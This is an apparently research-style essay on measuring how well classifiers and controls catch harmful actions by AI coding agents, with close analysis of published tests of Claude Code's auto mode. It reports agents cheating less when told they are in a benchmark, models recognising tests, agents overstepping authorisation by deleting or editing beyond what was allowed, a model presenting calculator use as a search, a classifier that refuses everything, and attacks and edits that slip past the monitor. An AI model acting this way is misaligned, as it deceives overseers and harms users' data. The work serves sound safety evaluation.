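A classifier can also meet an overall limit while missing far more of one kind of deletion than another. If it misses 2% of file deletions but 30% of database deletions, it could still meet a 5% limit on a calibration set made up mostly of file deletions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem by giving each type of field in an agent's tool calls its own threshold and limit, and pooling the types that it can't certify individually. Each threshold needs its own data, so a 5% limit at 95% confidence for each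 of five kinds of deletion would take 295 calibration failures, more than the company has in total.

### When a more accurate classifier catches less

A low base rate forces the company to use a strict threshold, and the most accurate classifier overall may not be the best one there. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared classifiers that write out their reasoning before a verdict with the same classifiers answering directly. These are the averages for a version of Llama-3-8B that they trained to detect unsafe text:

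| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe cases caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Unsafe cases caught at a 3% false alarm rate | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Unsafe cases caught at a 5% false alarm rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Reasoning made the classifier more accurate, but at a 1% false alarm rate, the version with reasoning caught only about a third as many unsafe cases as the version without it. At its default threshold, the reasoning version raised false alarms on 15.3% of safe texts.

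The cause was overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores were close to 0 or 1, including many of the wrong ones. In one example, a model initially gave a safe text a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. A threshold high enough to exclude the confident false alarms also excluded most of the correct detections. Without reasoning, the errors tended to have middling scores, so a strict threshold could separate them from the clearest unsafe cases.

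Reasoning did not always hurt, and it helped QwQ-32B spot answers that a source text doesn't support. On a set of questions about Covid-19, the model caught 70.6% of these answers at a 1% false alarm rate with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging each answer's scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked badly on safety tasks, and on several datasets it caught nothing at a 1% false alarm rate. This is probably because models use only a few different numbers, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

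Chegini and colleagues tested a limited set of models on texts, so their results may not hold for agents' commands or newer models. The results still show why the company should compare classifiers at the false alarm rate it can tolerate. Sreedhar and colleagues found that training with reasoning improved their guard models' F1 scores, but F1 at one threshold doesn't measure how many failures a model would catch at a much stricter one. Comparing classifiers at a low false alarm rate also requires many benign cases, because with only 100, a 1% rate is a single false alarm.

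### Limits learned from past runs

Some controls set limits on an agent's behaviour instead of on a classifier's score. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns what is normal from past attack-free runs, so this step needs no failure cases.

RATION groups past requests into categories, such as payments or scheduling. For each category, it lists the tools the agent used and sets limits on tool calls, on calls that change data or contact outsiders, and on tokens. Each limit is the 95th percentile of past runs. If the agent exceeds a limit, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half. It blocks any tool that isn't on the category's list. A language model also extracts explicit rules from the user's request, such as a permitted email recipient, and RATION enforces those too.

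Du and colleagues don't report how many past runs they used, but they probably based each limit on a small number. They sort the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, one of their four benchmarks, into 15 specific categories and a few catch-all ones. They build the limits from four fifths of the tasks and test on the rest. If the agent ran each task once, an average category had at most about five runs. With fewer than 20 runs, RATION's 95th percentile is the highest value observed.

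The reasoning behind conformal risk control implies that a new benign run has up to a one in six chance of exceeding the highest value from five earlier runs, if past and future runs are exchangeable. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 earlier runs. RATION can work with only five because exceeding a limit usually just leads to a second look. The tool list is stricter, since an agent can't use a tool that was missing from the five earlier runs, even if it needs it.

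RATION reduced the share of successful attacks from 62.5% to almost zero on AgentDojo, and from 53.7% to 1.4% on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. Most of the improvement on AgentDyn required no past runs. The explicit rules alone reduced the share to 9.1%, adding the tool lists reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the behavioural limits reduced it to 1.4%. On telecom tasks from another benchmark, DTap, adding the behavioural limits did not reduce successful attacks further.

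Du and colleagues also tested failures with no attacker, in which an agent meets a web error and starts searching where it shouldn't. When pages were missing, unsafe runs fell from 83.3% to none in 12 tasks. This is a clear improvement, although the upper bound on the unsafe rate is still 22%. When a service refused requests, unsafe runs fell from two in 18 to none, which could easily be luck.

A company launching a new agent has no past runs, so Du and colleagues tried a substitute. GPT-5.4 wrote synthetic requests, and the agent carried them out to produce the runs:

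| Benchmark | Successful attacks, past runs | Successful attacks, synthetic runs | Benign tasks completed, past runs | Benign tasks completed, synthetic runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap (telecom) | 6.4% | 7.3% | 72.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 1.4% | 1.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| AgentDojo | 0.04% | 0.09% | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| ASB | 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 48.3% |

Lists built from synthetic runs protected against attacks almost as well, but on ASB, a benchmark of tasks for specialised agents, they stopped the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. Du and colleagues don't identify the cause, but RATION may have blocked those tools that the real tasks needed and the synthetic runs had never used. A company that starts with synthetic runs could require a person's approval for unfamiliar tools until it has enough real runs to rebuild the lists.

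## When is a test set worth less than its size?

Sample size formulas assume that test cases are independent, resemble real failures, have correct labels and are still current. When one of these assumptions fails, a large test set can support a weaker claim than a small one.

### Many versions of a few cases

The coding company has 60 deletions for its final test, but needs 299 to show that its action classifier misses fewer than 1%. It could get 300 by writing 25 variants each of 12 deletions, changing the folder names and wording. But a classifier that catches one variant of a deletion will probably catch the others, so each extra variant adds little evidence.

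The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of variants per template, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. The correlation is 0 if those results are no more alike than results on unrelated cases, and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. Kaur gives the example of 25 variants per template and a *ρ* of 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal size, so the company's 300 cases would have an effective sample size of 88.

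Writing more variants can't make up for a lack of templates, because the effective size of any one group can't exceed 1/*ρ*. With a *ρ* of 0.1, even a thousand variants of one deletion are worth fewer than ten independent cases. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains this limit for repeated ratings by an AI judge.

The effective sample size is only an approximation. It describes how much a measured miss rate varies from test to test, but a bound after a clean test depends on the chance of seeing no misses at all. Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, which calculates that chance directly. The model gives each template its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution, so most templates can be easy and a few very hard. For an average miss rate *s*, *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the parameters of the distribution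 and the chance of no events in *n* related trials:

α = *s*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and β = (1 − *s*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*

P(no misses) = B(α, β + *n*) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function. Multiplying this chance across all the templates, and finding the *s* at which the product falls to 5%, gives the upper bound. The results for a clean test of 300 cases are:

| Test set | Bound if cases were independent | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
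|---|---|---|---|
| 60 templates, 5 variants each, *ρ* = 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 12 templates, 25 variants each, *ρ* = 0.1 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 12 templates, 25 variants each, *ρ* = 0.5 | 1.0% | 12% | 6.5% |

If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 cases support a weaker claim than the original 60 deletions would on their own (4.9%). The company should use all 60 as templates and write only a few variants of each.

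It also needs a value for *ρ*, which a test with no misses can't provide because every template gives the same result. Testing an older version of the classifier that missed some cases would give a rough estimate. If no such version exists, the company should assume a high value.

Borrowing a design effect from someone else's test is risky because measured values vary widely. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) estimates the effective size of a dataset with 25,028 rows from 500 questions at 812 or 1,290, depending on the method. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median design effect of 1.88 and a maximum of 31.5 across nine comparisons between models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions in 14 subjects.

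Repeated runs of the same task are related in the same way. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses on four prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in five samples. Users receive individual responses, but we can't calculate the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful because Anthropic didn't report how many were.

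### A clean result on the wrong cases

Suppose every deletion in the test removes files, but half the harmful deletions in real use remove database tables. A classifier that catches all file deletions and no table deletions would pass this test no matter how large it was, but miss half the harmful deletions in real use.

To extend a clean result to real use, the company needs what Kaur calls a linking assumption. For example, it might assume that no kind of deletion is more than three times as common in use as in the test, and that the cases within each kind are alike. The miss rate in use is then at most three times the rate on the test distribution, so a bound of 4.9% becomes 14.7%. If the test leaves out a kind of deletion that occurs in use, no multiple is large enough.

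Kaur also measured how far two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chats. On a word-based similarity score, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. A neural similarity measure gave 0.19 and 0.055.

This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary chats, but harmful requests should look different from them. The useful comparison for a miss rate would be with real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. The comparison with ordinary chats also covers only single prompts, so it doesn't show how well any set of agent trajectories matches real runs.

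A developer with access to real conversations can test on them directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed the last response from ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write its own. They used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. They also made predictions from prompts that had caused trouble in the past. In the 13 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the replayed conversations got the direction of the change right 12 times, and predictions from the troublesome prompts got it right 7 times.

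The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, but one behavior, using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, occurred 21 times as often as predicted in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the rarest behavior the method can estimate at about one in 200,000 messages. For the coding company, replaying old runs would supply plenty of realistic benign cases for measuring false alarms, but hardly any harmful deletions.

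### Written scenarios and real runs

Most of the company's failure cases will therefore have to be synthetic, and written scenarios tend to make the important facts too obvious. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give an example in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. In a short scenario, a model learns that its company will replace it tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. In their imitation of what an agent would really see, the replacement comes up in one email, surrounded by lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy.

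They also note that an agent, unlike a model answering questions, can choose from a huge range of actions, gets feedback after each step, and runs in software that supplies memory and prompts it to plan. They conclude that a model's answers to written scenarios are unlikely to represent what an agent built on it would do, although they call their evidence preliminary.

Controls can have the same problem. In a synthetic deletion case, the user's request might mention "the shared folder", while in a real run the only clue that the folder is shared might be a list of permissions that the agent read 40 steps earlier. A classifier could easily catch the synthetic deletion and miss the real one.

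One remedy is to build synthetic runs from real ones. Williams and colleagues did this with about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' coding agents, using a language model to simulate the outputs of the agents' tools. A second model was used to distinguish real endings from simulated ones, and at first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool outputs and read-only versions of network services. The company could use the same set-up to continue a real run up to a harmful deletion. It would still have to check that the deletion resembles a real one, which this experiment did not test.

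### Agents that recognise a test

Models are very good at spotting conventional tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations and agent runs as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of each group of conventional tests as tests, but 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

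It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the largest recent effect. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line cut cheating only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. If the effect is real, a company that ran 100 obvious tests with Fable 5.2 would collect about 7 failure cases, compared with about 34 from less obvious tests.

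*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The models may simply be more careful whenever a prompt suggests that the answer matters.

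Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in agent safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

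Anthropic's own reports do not establish how much test recognition changes a model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic said that recognition had so far only modestly affected the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5. In later figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, it linked recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much recognition changed those choices or in which direction.

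So the company has no standard correction to apply to its test results. Searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that models may recognise a test without saying so. The company can compare its agent's decisions in tests with similar decisions in real runs, as OpenAI has started to do.

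This matters most when the company tests the whole system or counts how often the agent fails. It matters less when the company tests the classifier on recorded deletions, because the agent has already acted and can't change its behaviour.

A test set can consist of near-copies and also be recognised by the model as a test. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the set consisted of many variants of three scenarios, and the model had shown that it recognised all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

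### When the judge is wrong

The company may have too many test runs for people to read, so it uses an AI judge to decide whether the control prevented the damage in each one. The answer isn't always obvious. For example, an agent that can't delete a folder might empty it instead.

Suppose the control's true miss rate is 5% and the company tests it on 1,000 failure cases. The judge recognises 90% of the misses but also reports a miss in 5% of the cases that the control handled correctly. It reports 45 of the 50 real misses and about 48 false ones, so the measured miss rate is 9.3%, nearly twice the true one. Other judges would give different results for the same control:

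| Real misses the judge recognises | Catches it reports as misses | Measured miss rate (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 0% | 3.0% |

The first row uses the error rates from an example by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show how to reverse the bias with a sample that people have also labelled. In terms of misses, their formula is:

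true miss rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of real misses that the judge labels as misses, and *f* is the share of catches that it wrongly labels as misses. For the judge in the example, the formula gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or 5%.

The company has to estimate *r* and *f* from the human labels, so the corrected rate is less certain than one would expect from the number of runs. With human labels on 100 real misses and 100 real catches, the 95% interval would run from about 0% to 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from *f*, because the control catches most cases. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

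*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for another method, prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error. If the judge reports 4 percentage points more misses than people do on a random sample, the company subtracts 4 points from the judge's overall rate. This method requires the sample to have the same mix of cases as the full test, but Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the company deliberately checks extra misses.

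An inaccurate judge can make the estimate worse. If people check 200 further cases, the method gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points for this judge, compared with 3.0 points from the 200 human labels alone. The judge is wrong in about 5% of cases, as often as the control misses, so its errors obscure the misses. A judge that was wrong in only 0.7% of cases could cut the margin to about 1.8 points. Arawjo describes a refinement that gives an inaccurate judge less weight, and sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled cases for reporting corrected results.

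Asking the same judge to rate an item repeatedly adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, treating ten ratings of an item as independent typically understated the standard error by a factor of 2.7, so the ten ratings were worth only about 1.4 independent ones.

The choice of judge can also determine a study's results. Nayan and colleagues scored the same kind of responses with an AI judge and with a keyword search. Of 140 possible framing effects, 21 were statistically significant with the AI judge and one with the keyword search.

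People make labelling errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if the human labels are wrong, the company measures how often the judge agrees with its reviewers, not how often the judge is right. Since reviewers often disagree about the type of an agent's failure, a second person should label at least some of the sample independently.

### Cases that have gone out of date

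A test set that is representative when the company collects it can stop being so after a new model or tool arrives. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed public chats from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with real use. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. However, errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. The old chats were mostly short and rarely involved tools, so the larger errors may have more to do with the chats' content than their age.

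Even data from the current model can become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' instructions complicate that comparison, but it suggests that the company should include recent runs in its test set.

Changing an agent's model can change its behaviour. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replayed 99 recorded runs with a new model, giving it the same inputs at each step. The new model reproduced none of the runs in full, while the original model reproduced all of them. The company can still check that its classifier catches old deletions, but the new model may delete things in other ways. Tests built from past incidents, like those OpenAI wrote for its long-running model, have the same weakness.

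### What old logs can show about a new control

The company may also want to change the control itself. Zhao and colleagues studied when it can predict the effect from existing logs.

Suppose a recorded run has four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a company is considering a control that ends a run at the first score above 0.94. The control would leave the first two actions unchanged and end the run before the third. It would have been too late to prevent harm at the second action, but it would have prevented harm at the fourth. If the log records only that harm occurred, the company can't tell whether the control would have prevented it. In a test on 300 runs, leaving out the timing of harm raised the lowest limit on the harm rate that Zhao and colleagues could establish from 6.4% to 15.9%.

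Logs are less useful for testing a control that refuses an action and lets the agent try something else. If the old system never refused anything, its logs don't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues had 7,200 recorded runs and two such controls. They had decided in advance to approve a control only if the data showed a harm rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%, but they could not decide whether to approve either control from the logs alone.

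They then restored the agent's working environment to its state just before each action that the control would have refused, and ran the agent from there:

| Control | Harm rate from logs alone | Harm rate with reruns | Harm rate in live test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Second | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests and used about half the agent calls that a suitably sized live test would have needed. The company can only do reruns if it plans ahead and saves the state of the files before risky actions.

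The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new control. When Zhao and colleagues announced a control in the agent's instructions, more runs aborted than they had predicted from the logs. They also used fairly small models that weren't trying to evade oversight, so the predictions may be less accurate for an agent that is trying to evade it.

### Attackers who wait until the test is over

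An attacker may change tactics in response to the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can tell when a system has been approved and can still interfere with it afterwards. If the attacker does nothing before approval, the test results look the same as they would with no attacker.

The test's guarantee holds for the period it covered, but neither more cases nor a stricter pass mark can limit what happens after approval. The company has to either keep checking live runs and be ready to withdraw approval, or restrict what outsiders can show the agent. In Singh's experiments, continued monitoring with the power to withdraw approval reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and the agent carried out fewer tasks.

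## What can 52 real cases show about one control?

Claude Code's auto mode, like the coding company's action classifier, decides whether each of an agent's actions may run. Anthropic and outside researchers have published test results for it, with miss rates from 5.7% to 81%, all of which could be correct.

### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier, which is a language model. Anthropic lets the agent read files, and edit those in the project folder, without a check, because users can review and undo edits through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool output, which might contain planted instructions.

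The check has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, answers yes or no. If it flags the action, the model looks at the case again and reasons before deciding. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three datasets. One consists of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The last column gives two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals calculated from the rounded results:

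| Dataset | Cases | Fast filter alone | Both stages | 95% range, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | 4% to 7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter correctly flagged. These account for most of the 17%. Without the reasoning stage, auto mode would block about one ordinary call in 12.

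Anthropic reports the 17% only as a percentage. Nine misses out of 52 is the only count that rounds to 17%, but the filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%). Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The interval is therefore based on assuming nine misses in 52 independent cases.

Even on that assumption, the true miss rate could be anywhere from one in 12 to almost one in three. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side of 17% would take around 220 cases. Anthropic says the set is small because, for each case, the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture and label it.

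The 52 cases also have to cover more than twenty blocking rules, against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and pushing code past review. Each rule therefore has two or three cases on average. If a rule had three cases and the classifier caught them all, its miss rate under that rule could still be as high as 63%. Some rules may have no cases at all. Anthropic gives only one miss rate for the whole set, so a company mainly worried about deletions can't get a miss rate for deletions from this test.

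The synthetic leaks give a much narrower range, but only for one kind of failure. They include data sent to outside websites and passwords hidden in web addresses, often in disguised form. The classifier catches most leaks of the kinds Anthropic generated, but this result doesn't show whether it would stop an agent from deleting someone else's branch.

The false alarm rate is the most precise of the three, although calls from the same session are related, so the real range is somewhat wider. It also reflects use only by Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at an outside company, the payroll firm Gusto, included a block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms alone could explain Gusto's figure.

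### Where the 52 cases came from

Anthropic took the overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The sample therefore leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

Suppose that Anthropic noticed half of all overeager actions, and that the classifier would miss 17% of those and 40% of the rest. Its overall miss rate would be 28.5%. The true rate seems more likely to be above 17% than below it, because a command that looks routine to a person may also look routine to a model. But it could still be lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Employees are well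 placed to notice this kind of mistake, so the set could contain an unusually large share of the classifier's hardest cases.

Anthropic also used the same 52 cases during development, to tune the fast filter and to compare versions of the classifier that could read different amounts of the session. It tried to fix the permission errors by rewording the instructions, but every attempt did more harm than good. Each case changes the result by almost two percentage points, so luck on two or three cases could have decided which version did best. Reusing the cases makes the 17% more likely to be too low than too high, though the failed fixes suggest that Anthropic did not fit the classifier very closely to those cases.

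The figure is also old, as it comes from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's model and its inputs. The August results do not include a new figure for real overeager actions.

### What the August 2026 tests add

The 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which provides a human comparison that the March tests lacked. The classifier missed 11% of the same commands, with an uncertainty range of about 9% to 13% if the cases were independent. Each tester is a separate trial of human attention, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it reused a few dozen, the evidence about the classifier is much weaker than 1,053 independent trials would provide.

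The human figure depends heavily on the setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people without a software background to approve or deny every action in a simulated day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. Only four of the 34 stopped the agent from calling the airport, while 27 stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling.

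Fatigue can't explain the whole gap between 59.6% and 13.6%, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what each action would do, and more than a third of the prompts they saw were for actions they had not requested. By contrast, Anthropic's testers saw technical commands that were nearly always safe, as developers do.

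A person who receives a warning may also ignore it. In another of Yan's groups, a model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them. Auto mode usually avoids this problem because the classifier blocks the action instead of referring it to a person.

In the review of real users' sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

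This comparison has two weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no serious harm. There is no evidence that this happened, but Anthropic would have to publish the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode to rule it out.

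Apollo Research's synthetic attacks instead test whether the classifier can stop deliberately malicious actions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

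If the 720 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate for each model is 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack and may nearly always have the same outcome. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound is 4%. The right bound is somewhere between these two, but Anthropic's figures don't show where.

The test provides much less evidence about the classifier than about the models. With all checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. A classifier that did nothing would then have about a 13% chance of producing the same clean result. To measure what auto mode contributes, Trajectory Labs would need attacks that often succeed without it.

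In OpenAI's Codex, for example, automatic review clearly reduced the success rate of the same attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the figures may no longer apply.

Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the models in the test, and an attacker who practises on the current system might do better. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack, reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, that got past auto mode about 80% of the time. The clean result on 72 scenarios does not extend to attacks of a different kind.

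### Outside tests with unclear permission

The highest published miss rate comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting code branches. Some requests named a single target, and others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each case.

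The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the answer key. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81% (range 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes (19.8%).

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from actions that never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, so it missed all 51 harmful edits. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions that did reach it, or 70.3%.

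The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of jobs. The job of deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Across the other three jobs, auto mode missed 37 of 58 harmful actions, or 64%.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 requests with newer software in November (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's agent, now running on Sonnet 5.5, submitted only 24 actions that went beyond the answer key. The classifier missed 13 of them (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%). Codex missed 78 of 84 such actions and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35, so the weakness is not specific to Anthropic.

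The drop from 81% to 54% is not good evidence that auto mode improved. Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the classifier, so the earlier figure to compare is 70%. With 24 cases, the range around 54% is about 33% to 74%, which includes 70%. The agent had also changed and may have produced easier or harder cases.

The classifier also judged the same actions differently from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions twice, it missed 10 (42%) the first time and 16 (67%) the second. A company that tests a classifier once on a small set could easily mistake variation of this size for the effect of an update.

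### What counts as a miss

Many of these misses involve rules that nobody had told the classifier. Across the three products, the agents submitted 143 actions that went beyond the answer key, and 132 of these broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool output. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own.

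Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that named the permitted owner, environment and software component. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2 of 24, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the three agents redid the tasks from the start with the added sentence, none submitted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions often won't be. Even so, writing down what the agent may touch takes far less work than collecting hundreds of failure cases, and the coding company should probably do it first.

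The missing rules only partly explain the classifier's failures. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and gives a vague request to clean up branches as an example. Under that instruction, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions even without knowing the exact rule.

A stronger model did not solve the problem, though it looked much better on miss rate alone. When Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier's model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 had refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

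### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

A classifier that reads only requests and commands cannot detect some failures. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

They ran these tasks in Claude Code with auto mode's own rules and two stages, but used a model from another company as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and in 14.8% of 682 other tasks, where the danger was more often visible. These percentages are not miss rates, because they count tasks that ended in harm. A classifier running on Claude might have done better.

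Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the approving model what changed. Harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell to 6.9%, and the system blocked only 2% of the safe twins. More examples of dangerous commands would not have produced this improvement, because the harmful and safe versions of a task use the same command.

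### Why the miss rates differ so much

Here are the miss rates together, with the number of dangerous actions behind each:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks after repairs, August | Not published | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% |
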